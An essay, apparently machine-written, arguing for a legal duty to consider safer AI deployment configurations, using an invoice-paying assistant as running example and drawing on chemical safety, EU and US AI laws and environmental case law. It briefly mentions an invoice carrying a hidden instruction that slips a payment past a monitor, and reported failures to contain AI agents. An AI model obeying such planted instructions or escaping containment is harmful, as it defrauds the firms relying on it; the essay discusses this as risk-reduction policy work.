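# Designing an enforceable safer-alternatives requirement for AI deployment

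## What a safer-alternatives requirement is

A safer-alternatives requirement is a legal duty to look for a less hazardous way of doing something before relying on safeguards. It rests on a distinction in safety engineering between removing a hazard and guarding against it. For example, a water utility that disinfects with chlorine gas keeps tanks of poisonous gas on site. It can protect people from leaks with detectors, alarms and an evacuation plan, or it can eliminate the gas by switching to liquid bleach.

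A company faces the same choice when it sets up an AI assistant to handle its invoices. One version of the assistant can send payments, while a second program watches for suspicious ones. Another version can only read invoices and draft payments, which a clerk then sends. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice might get a payment past the monitoring program in the first version. In the second, the same trick produces at most a bad draft, though a careless clerk could still approve it.

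The duty can take a weaker or a stronger form. An analyse-only duty requires a firm to study and document its alternatives but lets it carry on as planned. An adopt-unless-infeasible duty requires the firm to use the safer alternative unless it shows that the alternative is infeasible. American rules for chemical plants and oil refineries include both kinds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged California to make refineries apply inherently safer systems analysis "to the greatest extent feasible".

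### Inherent safety and the hierarchy of controls

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". Three years earlier, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. Kletz argued that before adding equipment to contain a dangerous material, engineers should ask whether they needed the material, or needed so much of it.

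Engineers now call this inherent safety. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024), a California county's guidance for its refineries and chemical plants, defines a process as inherently safer if it reduces or eliminates a hazard in a way that is "permanent and inseparable" from the process. The guidance lists four strategies. The AI counterparts below are analogies, and some fit better than others.

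- **Minimise:** use less of the hazardous substance. A deployer might let the assistant read this month's invoices and not the whole accounts archive.
- **Substitute:** replace the substance with a less hazardous one. A fixed script that matches invoices to purchase orders could take the place of a general-purpose model.
- **Moderate:** keep the substance but use it under gentler conditions, such as lower pressure. The nearest equivalent is probably an assistant that can make only small payments to known suppliers.
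- **Simplify:** remove complexity that invites mistakes. One assistant with two tools is easier to get right than five that pass work to each other.

Safety engineers rank inherent safety first in the hierarchy of hazard controls. Contra Costa Health's version has four levels, and the chemical examples in this table come from the county.

| Level | Chemical plant | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
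| Inherent | Water replaces a flammable solvent | The assistant cannot send payments |
| Passive | A wall around a tank holds any spill | Payments come from a separate account, so a loss cannot reach the firm's other money |
| Active | A switch stops the pump when the tank is 90% full | A monitor blocks payments to unknown payees |
| Procedural | Workers need a permit for welding and other hot work | Staff must review a sample of payments each week |

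Only the inherent level removes the hazard. Measures at the other levels leave it in place and are meant to make an accident less likely or less severe. The order reflects how much each level depends on other things working. A wall works with nobody watching, a switch needs a working sensor, and a procedure needs a person to follow it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a similar ranking for machinery. Designers first avoid the hazard or limit its force, then add protective mechanisms such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown, and only then rely on warnings to the user.

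The ranking is a presumption and can be wrong in a given case. Bleach, for example, gives off chlorine gas if someone mixes it with acid. Safety specialists call it a regrettable substitution when a replacement proves as bad as the original or worse. Contra Costa Health tells review teams to ask whether the supposedly safer design would raise the overall risk.

### The steps of an alternatives analysis

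An alternatives analysis is the written comparison of a proposed way of working with the other ways of reaching the same result. Its generic steps are these:

1. State the purpose. "Pay supplier invoices correctly and on time" leaves room for several methods, whereas "deploy an autonomous payments agent" leaves room for one.
2. List the options. For AI these include a smaller model, a narrow tool, fewer permissions, a process without AI, and no deployment.
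3. Compare the hazards, including any that an alternative would introduce.
4. Test whether each safer option is feasible.
5. Decide, and record the reasons.
6. Revisit the decision when the facts behind it change.

The county's procedure for new plants is much the same. A team with a mix of backgrounds first identifies the hazards, then asks whether the plant could use safer chemicals or hold less of the hazardous ones, and what information is still missing. Ideally it does this when the firm is choosing its technology, again when engineers settle the equipment and layout, and again during basic design, because changes are easier to make early on. The firm records the different ways it could make the product and the criteria and method it used to choose among them. If the team works from a checklist and skips an item that applied, it must write down why, so that it cannot dismiss an inconvenient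 alternative by never mentioning it.

Contra Costa Health also warns firms not to cite licensed, proprietary technology as a reason to avoid the analysis. Most companies that use AI buy or rent someone else's model, so drafters should expect them to make the same excuse.

### The basic AI terms

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or acting on websites.

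Permissions are the data an AI system can read and the actions it can take without further approval. A safeguard is an added measure, such as a filter, a monitor or an approval step, that interrupts or limits harm without removing the hazard. A deployment configuration is the model together with the tools, permissions, safeguards and human supervision arranged for one purpose. The two invoice assistants are different configurations even if they run on the same model.

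The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. In the EU AI Act's list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*), the closest term to developer is "provider", which also covers a firm that commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an invoice agent on a rented model for its own use can therefore be both provider and deployer.

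### Limiting autonomy, generality and intelligence

A duty to consider safer alternatives is of little use if none exist. The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the best-supported case that they do. It is a research agenda and does not propose a legal duty.

Bengio and colleagues separate three properties of an AI system: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how broad its scope is) and intelligence (how competent it is at a task). Risk generally rises with each, and systems that score high on all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which is highly intelligent at predicting protein structures but has little autonomy or generality, is easy to control. So is a robotic lawnmower, which has autonomy but little generality or intelligence.

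Designers can limit an AI system's autonomy, generality and intelligence separately. To limit autonomy, they can confine an agent to a "sandbox", a closed environment that restricts what it can affect. They can also give it only the capabilities its current task needs, a principle called least privilege. In Bengio and colleagues' account, developers tie permissions to the task, while deployers adapt them to their setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation. To limit generality, researchers use "machine unlearning", which suppresses what a model can do in a dangerous field such as biological weapons. To limit intelligence, a deployer picks a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues write that state-of-the-art intelligence is "very often not needed", since people commonly ask chat systems for facts, summaries or ideas.

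That last observation is about everyday chat and applies only loosely to a firm that wants to automate its payments. Bengio and colleagues concede that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Someone able to retrain a model can undo even tamper-resistant unlearning after several hundred training steps. A weak model is not automatically safe, because a user can sometimes combine harmless answers into a harmful result.

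Adler and Klaes are more pessimistic about inherent limits. They accept inherently safe design for autonomous systems as long as it does not reduce usefulness too much, and find that "very often" it does. Their example is a robot that works beside people. A permanent cap on the speed and force of its gripper makes it safer but also slower all the time, whereas a protective function could slow it only when somebody comes near.

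Both views can be right about different jobs. The gripper's limit hampers every movement it makes. Removing the invoice assistant's power to send payments takes up some of a clerk's time, which may be trivial at ten invoices a day and prohibitive at ten thousand. General claims about what AI tasks need cannot settle such cases, which is a fair argument for making firms analyse each deployment.

### Whether AI law already imposes the duty

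Neither the EU AI Act, nor the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, nor California's SB 53 imposes a safer-alternatives requirement. Other jurisdictions, including New York and Illinois, have their own AI laws, which a drafter would have to check separately.

The AI Act comes closest to a safer-alternatives requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible" before they turn to other measures, but they need not compare the system with other ways of meeting its purpose. This duty does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers.

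The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add mitigations or restrict the model and then assess it again. A developer can skip outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, partly through capability scores that are no higher, but this comparison does not require anyone to choose the safer model.

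SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text archived by AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, describe their mitigations and report critical safety incidents, but they can do all of this without considering an alternative.

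A configuration with a small risk can pass a test of acceptable risk even if an equally useful one would carry almost none. A safer-alternatives requirement would at least make the firm write down the safer configuration, and a stronger form would make the firm adopt it or prove it infeasible.

### Where chemicals and AI models differ

A regulator can list hazardous chemicals by name because toxicity is a property of the substance. Chlorine is toxic in every plant that holds it, although quantity, temperature and pressure affect how bad a release would be. The hazard of an AI model depends far more on how people use it. The same model can summarise invoices without access to anything else, or pay them after an administrator changes one setting.

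There is some further evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues report that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. The EU code lists access to tools, computing power and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk. Developers who sign it must update their risk report if new tools or extra computing power undermine their case that the risk is acceptable.

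In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating a hazard as a state of the whole system, including people and institutions, and concludes that nobody can make AI safe through the model alone. One of Dobbe's examples is crime-prediction software. Engineers can correct bias in its outputs, but if officers already concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, they will keep making more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version, so switching to a "safer" model would not remove the hazard.

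The contrast has limits, because some hazards are in the model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and alter it, and nobody can recall it. What the model learned in training then travels with it, much as toxicity travels with a chemical. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to being taught the subject afterward as models that had received only later-stage fixes. Of the AI measures discussed here, removing hazardous text from the training data is perhaps the closest to what chemical engineers call inherent safety.

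Withdrawing a permission makes an AI system safer, but the change is neither permanent nor inseparable from the system. An assistant that cannot send payments is safer only until somebody restores that permission. A tool with no payment function at all would be a more durable safeguard, because restoring the hazard would take new software. Permissions are also easy to change, which makes the safer option easy to try. A chemical plant may have to rebuild a production line to change its solvent, while a deployer can often withdraw a permission in minutes and see what stops working. Firms will therefore find it harder to argue that a safer configuration is infeasible, but they can also abandon one more easily after the analysis is done. The analysis has to compare deployment configurations, and whoever drafts the rule must decide which changes to a configuration require a new analysis.

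## When an analysis is required and when it must be redone

The rule must specify when a deployment first needs an alternatives analysis and when a finished analysis is out of date. An AI agent's permissions can change daily, and if every change required a full analysis, firms would soon copy the previous one. If the rule covered only the largest models, no one would analyze deployments of smaller models, such as an invoice assistant.

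### What existing laws cover

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and all three count the revenue of a developer's affiliates. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York then amended its RAISE Act to match SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In a pre-signing text of that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire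 an outside auditor start a year later.

The EU AI Act has one test for general-purpose models and another for AI in sensitive uses and regulated products. The EU postponed the duties for those uses and products in an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

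| Law | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York; universities doing academic research are exempt | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | 1 January 2027, with some duties probably from 2028 |
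| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10^25 operations, which the EU presumes to pose "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | AI in products that EU product law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

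These thresholds may change. California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to cover as an open question.

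### Training compute and company size

A compute threshold is easy to apply, since developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it. It also spares small firms. But there is little justification for the specific number. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had exceeded it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

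Some capable models will still fall below the threshold. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. It can also train a model less and let it compute longer over each answer, which the threshold doesn't count. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed that coverage. The EU has more room to respond because its Commission can change the threshold itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models individually.

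A revenue threshold is harder to avoid by setting up subsidiaries, because the states count affiliates. But it misses a laboratory that has billions from investors and few customers. The FRONTIER Act, a draft federal bill, addresses this by counting spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a "large" developer under the draft as one that has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A revenue threshold may also cover more firms than legislators intended. An interviewee in Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* said $500 million "is actually not that much money" for a growing AI company.

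For a safer-alternatives requirement, the more serious defect is that compute and revenue triggers put the duty on the wrong firm. CSIS observes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers. But the deployer decides whether an invoice agent can send payments, and the developer may never learn that the agent exists. A compute trigger would require a frontier developer to analyse a model that can only chat, while a small company could give a weaker model access to its bank account without any analysis.

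In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring openness from developers, because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a fair defence of what the states require of developers, but it also counts against the 10^26 threshold, which is itself a prescriptive rule and is becoming outdated for the same reason.

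### Area of use

The EU's high-risk list applies regardless of model size, so it covers a program that ranks job applicants even if the model is small. The Center for Data Innovation cites laws in Colorado, Illinois and California on automated decisions and discrimination that similarly apply based on how people use a system. Use is a more natural trigger than compute for a duty that starts from a stated purpose, because the deployer has to know what the AI system is for.

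According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of use-based rules argue that these leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules reply that theirs give users that freedom. Carnegie Endowment adds that use-based rules can be as onerous as model-based ones, and often more so. This is plausible because a list of uses affects every school and employer that buys a covered product.

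A list also misses uses its drafters did not foresee. Paying a company's suppliers is on no EU list, so a rule based on those lists would not cover the invoice agent, however much money it controls. Firms can also avoid the rule by how they describe their systems. Article 6 of the AI Act exempts some systems in listed areas if they perform only a "narrow procedural task" or prepare for a human assessment, and the provider first judges whether its own system qualifies. A vendor might call its applicant-ranking tool a "sorting aid" to claim the exemption. The Act closes part of this gap by treating any system in those areas that profiles individuals as high-risk, and a drafter who borrows the list should include that clause too.

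### Permissions

A permissions trigger requires an analysis when an AI system can do certain things without a person's approval. The list might include sending money, deleting records that have no backup, changing software that customers rely on, and reading medical files. The trigger would cover an invoice assistant that makes payments but not one that only prepares drafts. It also gives firms a reason to choose the safer configuration at the outset, since a firm that withholds the permission doesn't have to write an analysis.

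The list needs limits, or it will cover nearly everything. For example, most office agents can send email, which is irreversible once someone reads it. A drafter could count payments only above a set monthly total, personal data only above a set number of people, and messages only if they bind the firm or go to the public.

Firms may try to stay under any limit by splitting up a deployment. Suppose the trigger for an analysis is €10,000 of payments a month. A firm that pays €60,000 a month could run seven copies of its agent, each handling a few suppliers and staying under the limit. It could also divide the work by function, so that one agent picks the invoices to pay, a second writes the payment file, and an ordinary script sends the file to the bank at midnight. Neither agent has permission to pay anyone, but the money still leaves without a person deciding anything.

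EU pollution law has long dealt with the same trick by adding capacities together. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, which requires permits for large industrial plants, authorities total the capacities of similar activities at one installation before comparing them with the threshold. An AI rule would count together all components that serve one stated purpose or use each other's outputs, including ordinary software that carries out a model's decisions. It should also disregard nominal approvals, such as those of a clerk who approves 600 payments an hour and so has only six seconds for each.

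Permissions are a poor measure of the harm a system can cause through its output. A chatbot can explain how to make a poison with no permission beyond answering. The applicant-ranking tool only reads files and produces a score, and the harm occurs when a manager trusts the score.

### Predicted severity of harm

Severity seems the most direct trigger, since the rule is meant to prevent serious harm. The three state laws already define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS contrasts this with the EU's wider approach, which also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

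A firm must study its hazards before it can predict their severity, so it has to do much of the analysis to find out whether the analysis is required. The firm also benefits from a low estimate. It can leave out scenarios that would raise the estimate, or split a deployment until no part of it could cause a large loss. The words "single incident" also allow one large loss to be counted as many small ones. If one flaw in a popular payments agent costs a thousand companies $1 million each, the total is $1 billion, but each company can report a separate $1 million incident.

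A severity test works better if firms must assume that their safeguards fail. American chemical plants already do something similar when they calculate a worst-case release for the Environmental Protection Agency. They may count a passive barrier, such as a containment wall, but not a device that has to switch on. For the invoice agent, the worst case would be the balance it can access on a day when the monitor misses everything. Because that figure is still an estimate, severity is better suited to deciding how thorough an analysis must be than whether one is required.

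### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer is often the first to use its newest model, and may give it access to source code, computing clusters and the weights of other models. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

SB 53 only partly covers internal use. In the text archived by AGORA, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model to itself need not publish the report that accompanies a release. Large developers' safety frameworks must still cover internal use, including decisions to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic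 risk from internal use. New York requires similar summaries.

A safer-alternatives rule that used SB 53's definition of "deploy" would therefore exempt some of the most powerful configurations. A permissions trigger avoids this if it depends on what the AI system can do, regardless of who uses it. The trigger needs an exception for experiments, because researchers may try hundreds of configurations in a week. A workable rule would exempt short tests in a closed environment and cover any agent with lasting access to the company's real code, model weights or outside networks.

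### Fixed intervals and events

The simplest way to keep an analysis current is to set a date for the next one. Existing intervals vary widely. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and the RAISE Act requires them to file a disclosure statement every two years. California's refinery rule requires a new analysis every five years, and major changes also trigger one.

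AI models change much faster than that. Anthropic released new models in six different months of 2025, and CSIS dates the restricted release of its Mythos model to April 2026. Another interviewee in the Capitol News Illinois article said that model capabilities double every four months. That figure is only a rough guide because there is no agreed unit for capability. At that rate, a capability would grow eightfold in one year and about 4,000-fold in four. Several generations of models would appear between yearly reviews. Quarterly reviews would keep up, but they would require four analyses a year even for deployments in which nothing had changed.

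Events are better triggers than a fixed schedule where a firm can recognise them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, uses both, requiring developers to report on automated AI research every quarter and whenever something material changes.

**New permissions** are the clearest trigger for redoing the analysis, because the deployer makes the change and the system's settings record it. The new configuration should be compared with the one in the last analysis. Otherwise a firm could raise its agent's payment limit by 5% each month, call every step minor, and end the year with a limit about 80% higher.

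**Model updates** are harder to handle. A deployer that rents a model may not know that the developer has altered it, so the developer would need a duty to give notice. It is also hard to define in advance which updates matter. SB 53 leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks when a model is "substantially modified". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) finds that specific rules give certainty and are easier to enforce but date quickly and encourage box-ticking, whereas broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Permissions suit a specific rule. For model updates, a firm could rerun a fixed set of tests and redo the full analysis only if the results worsen or the new model can do something relevant that the old one could not.

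Whether an **incident** triggers a new analysis depends on how the rule defines one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and suggests that uncertainty over the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that a payments agent losing $5 million would not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The bar for reassessment should be much lower, and near misses should count. If a clerk happens to catch a fraudulent payment that the monitor let through, the firm has learned that its safeguard is weaker than its analysis assumed.

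### When a safer alternative arrives

A firm has little reason to go looking for news that its configuration is no longer the safest available. The EU's industrial emissions regime gives that job to public authorities. It works in these steps:

1. The European Commission gathers evidence from governments, industry and environmental groups on the "best available techniques" for a type of plant, such as a cement works.
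2. It publishes formal conclusions, including the emission levels that plants using those techniques achieve.
3. National authorities then have four years to reconsider the permit of every plant whose main activity the conclusions cover, to update the permit if necessary, and to make sure that the plant complies.

The four years therefore include the time a plant needs to install new equipment. Authorities must reopen a permit sooner in some cases, for instance if the plant's pollution is serious enough or safe operation requires a different technique. The Commission aims to revise its reference documents within eight years, so a technique that just misses one revision could take about twelve years to become binding on an existing plant.

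Twelve years is far too long for AI, but the method is worth copying. A public body decides that an alternative is proven, and every firm's deadline runs from the date that decision is published. Firms can't claim they hadn't heard of the alternative, and they don't have to react to every vendor's announcement. The period can be much shorter where the alternative needs only a change of settings. Six months would probably be enough to withdraw a permission or add a narrow payment tool, but replacing a whole system would take longer. The weak point is the public body, which would need enough staff to test alternatives and the resolve to list them despite lobbying by vendors of rival products.

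### The cost of switching

Frequent reassessment can make a deployment less safe. Staff learn a model's typical mistakes, such as misreading credit notes, and engineers tune their monitors to catch them. A replacement that scores better overall may fail in ways nobody has learned to check for. A firm that needs three weeks to test a new model on its invoices and switches every two months will also spend 18 weeks of the year testing.

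To give firms certainty, the regulator could promise that once a firm has completed a sound analysis, no newly listed alternative will force it to switch for a fixed period, such as a year. The promise should cover only improvements elsewhere in the market. It should lapse if the firm gives the system a new permission or has an incident, because the analysis then no longer describes what the firm is running. The promise also cannot bind the developer, which may withdraw the model the firm is using during the year.

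When an approval expires, the firm has to act in order to continue, so an understaffed regulator does not have to find the firm first. Under the AI Act, when an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for products, and renewal requires a reassessment. New York's disclosure statements are a weaker example, since they record who owns a developer and are not approvals. Morrison Foerster gives the penalty for operating without a current statement as $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any developer large enough to have to file a statement.

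Expiry can be hard to enforce, because a regulator will hesitate to switch off a service that people depend on, and firms will know it. With AI, the sanction can be milder than closure. When an analysis lapses, the agent could keep running but lose the permission that made the analysis necessary. The invoice assistant would go back to drafting payments for a clerk to send, which is inconvenient enough to make the firm renew on time.

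### A recommended combination

The main trigger for an analysis should be permissions, counted together across everything that serves the same purpose. This should apply to internal use as well. Area of use should be a second, independent trigger, to cover tools such as the applicant-ranker, and the EU's high-risk list is a starting point for defining it. Training compute should matter only for choices that only developers can make, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Predicted severity should determine the depth of the analysis. The deadlines below are judgements, since no one has yet run such a rule for AI.

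| Event | What the firm must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a permission or raises a limit | Redo the analysis | Before the change |
| The model changes | Rerun the tests, and redo the analysis if they show new or greater hazards | Before the new model goes live, or within two weeks for an urgent security fix |
| An incident or near miss occurs | Reopen the part of the analysis that it contradicts | 30 days |
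| The regulator lists a safer alternative | Add it to the comparison | Six months, or at the end of the year of certainty if that is later |
| None of these | Renew the analysis, or lose the permission | 12 months |

This combination would miss a general chatbot that gives dangerous advice outside the listed areas, unless its developer crossed the compute line and faced a decision that the rule covers. It would also miss harm spread over many small deployments. If ten thousand shops each ran the same agent below the payment limit, one flaw could empty all their accounts on the same night. Gradual changes in people's behavior would be missed too. A clerk who read every draft in January may be approving them unread by June, although the model and its permissions are the same, and no event in the table would reveal this before the yearly renewal.

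## Stating the purpose of a deployment

Once a deployment needs an alternatives analysis, the firm has to write down what the deployment is for. The wording can determine the result before anyone compares hazards. Suppose a phone company wants to use AI in customer service. If its stated purpose is "provide a general agent for staff", every narrow tool fails by definition. If the purpose is "answer billing questions correctly within a minute", the company could use a small model that reads bills, a good search page, or perhaps more staff.

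A firm can write the first version without meaning to cheat. Managers often start with a product they have seen and then describe it.

### How American courts treat narrow purposes

American environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major projects they build, fund or approve, and to discuss alternatives. The Act requires only analysis, so an agency may study a cleaner option and still reject it. Agencies need to discuss only alternatives that would serve the project's purpose, which gives opponents a reason to sue over how an agency has defined that purpose.

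In 1991 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey*. Toledo, Ohio, wanted to expand an airport for a cargo airline that was then flying from Fort Wayne, Indiana. The Federal Aviation Administration defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and thereby strengthen the city's economy. It studied only two options in depth, approving the expansion or withholding approval. Residents argued that it should have considered Fort Wayne too. The court sided with the agency because a hub in Fort Wayne would not help Toledo.

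Judge Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, explained the logic with the example of a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If the reactor is meant to supply energy to New England, one in northern New York might do as well. If it is also meant to create jobs in Vernon, a reactor in New York is a much poorer substitute. Thomas held that agencies should take an applicant's goals into account, and that courts should accept any reasonable definition of the agency's goals. An agency may not define its goals so narrowly that only one option can meet them, or so broadly that the options are endless.

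The Seventh Circuit was less trusting in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to create a lake that would supply both the city and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the dam, considered only single sources that could supply both. The court found that the real goal was water for two customers, who might get it from two places. Marion, for instance, could perhaps connect to an existing pipeline seven miles from its treatment plant. The judges thought that a single lake might well be the best answer, but they cancelled the permit because the Corps had assumed this without testing it.

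The two courts disagree about whose goal counts. The *Simmons* court looked to the "general goal" of the project, whatever the applicant prefers. The *Burlington* majority had already rejected that approach, asking who would distinguish general goals from specific ones. That is a fair question, and a drafter has to answer it by naming who makes the distinction.

Courts now defer more to agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a 3,600-page environmental report on an 88-mile railway in Utah. A lower court had faulted the report for not fully analysing the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to agencies on NEPA reports, including on which alternatives are feasible. The dispute was about the effects of separate projects rather than a statement of purpose,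 but the instruction is broad enough to make purposes harder to challenge as well. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of later rulings, finds that agencies won more than 80% of them.

One of the exceptions, *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025), was about purpose. The Forest Service planned to expand visitor facilities at Alaska's Mendenhall Glacier, partly to accommodate 2% more visitors a year, reaching a million by 2050. It compared six ways of expanding with doing nothing, but all six assumed the same growth. The Service described the 2% as a fact estimated from data, but the judge called it a policy choice because visitor numbers could rise that far only if the Service gave tour companies more permits. The Service had ruled out limiting visitors because a limit would not meet its stated purpose, although the judge thought a plan for a recreation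 area might include one to make visits better.

A forecast can do the same in an AI deployment. If the stated purpose is to "process 40% more invoices next year without hiring", the words "without hiring" rule out every alternative that takes up a clerk's time, even though the purpose looks like a plain business need. *Miller* also shows that a long list of options proves little if they all share the assumption in dispute.

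In these cases, courts defer to a public agency, which is supposed to be neutral about the project. Under an AI rule, the firm would write the purpose, so deferring to the firm would mean deferring to the applicant. If a regulator could reject a purpose, courts would probably defer to the regulator, which would make its rejections easier to defend.

### The wetlands permit rule

The rule for building in wetlands is closer to what someone drafting an AI rule needs, because it requires builders to adopt a less harmful alternative unless doing so is infeasible. Anyone who wants to put dredged or fill material into US waters needs a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. *Restrictions on discharge*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires the Corps to refuse the permit if a "practicable" alternative would do less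 harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative would cause other significant environmental damage.

An alternative is practicable if it is available and the applicant could carry it out, given cost, existing technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes". Land the applicant does not own can count if the applicant could reasonably obtain it. Doing the project without filling any water can also count.

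The rule uses two versions of the purpose. The basic purpose is the bare activity, such as housing. The overall purpose is more specific, such as building about 40 townhouses within commuting distance of a certain city. The EPA and U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Joint guidance for clarifying and applying the terms “basic purpose” and “overall project purpose”* (2026) confirms that the basic purpose is for deciding whether a project is "water dependent", meaning that it has to be in or next to the water. For a developer who wants to build the townhouses on a marsh, the rule works like this:

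1. A marsh is a "special aquatic site", a category that also includes mud flats and coral reefs.
2. Housing does not need to be in a marsh, so the project is not water dependent. The Corps therefore presumes that practicable sites outside such areas exist.
3. It also presumes that those sites would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem.
4. The developer gets the permit only by clearly demonstrating otherwise, and by meeting the rule's other conditions on matters such as water quality and endangered species.

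The presumption in step 2 would not apply to a marina, because a marina has to be on the water, but the presumption in step 3 would. The Corps would still have to refuse the permit if it found a practicable and less harmful alternative.

Splitting the purpose in two makes the presumption hard to avoid. The developer can add detail to the overall purpose, but housing still doesn't need to be built in a marsh. The overall purpose is easier to manipulate. EPA (2006) reproduces a 1989 objection to a Corps analysis that the Environmental Protection Agency considered biased towards the applicant's aim, a profitable high-density housing project on land it already owned. Courts do sometimes accept a narrow purpose. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Envtl. Defense Ctr. v. Wood* summarises a case in which a court let the Corps limit an electronics company's search to the area around Eugene,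 Oregon, because the company had shown legitimate economic reasons for building there.

The presumption is also weaker in court than its wording suggests. Under *Friends of the Capital Crescent Trail v. USACE* (2020), the Corps doesn't have to provide any particular level of detail to show that an applicant has overcome the presumption. It only needs evidence that it took a hard look at the proposals and reached a meaningful conclusion.

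An AI rule could apply the same presumption whenever a deployment's basic purpose does not require the hazardous permission. Paying suppliers, for example, does not require software that sends money without approval, so the regulator would presume that a safer configuration exists unless the firm showed otherwise. The presumption would not apply to blocking a stolen card in the half-second before a payment goes through, because the software has to act alone. Most office tasks are probably more like paying suppliers, so the presumption would apply to them.

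### Functional substitution

Chemists use a method called functional substitution to find the purpose behind a product. They ask what function a hazardous substance serves, and then whether anyone needs that function.

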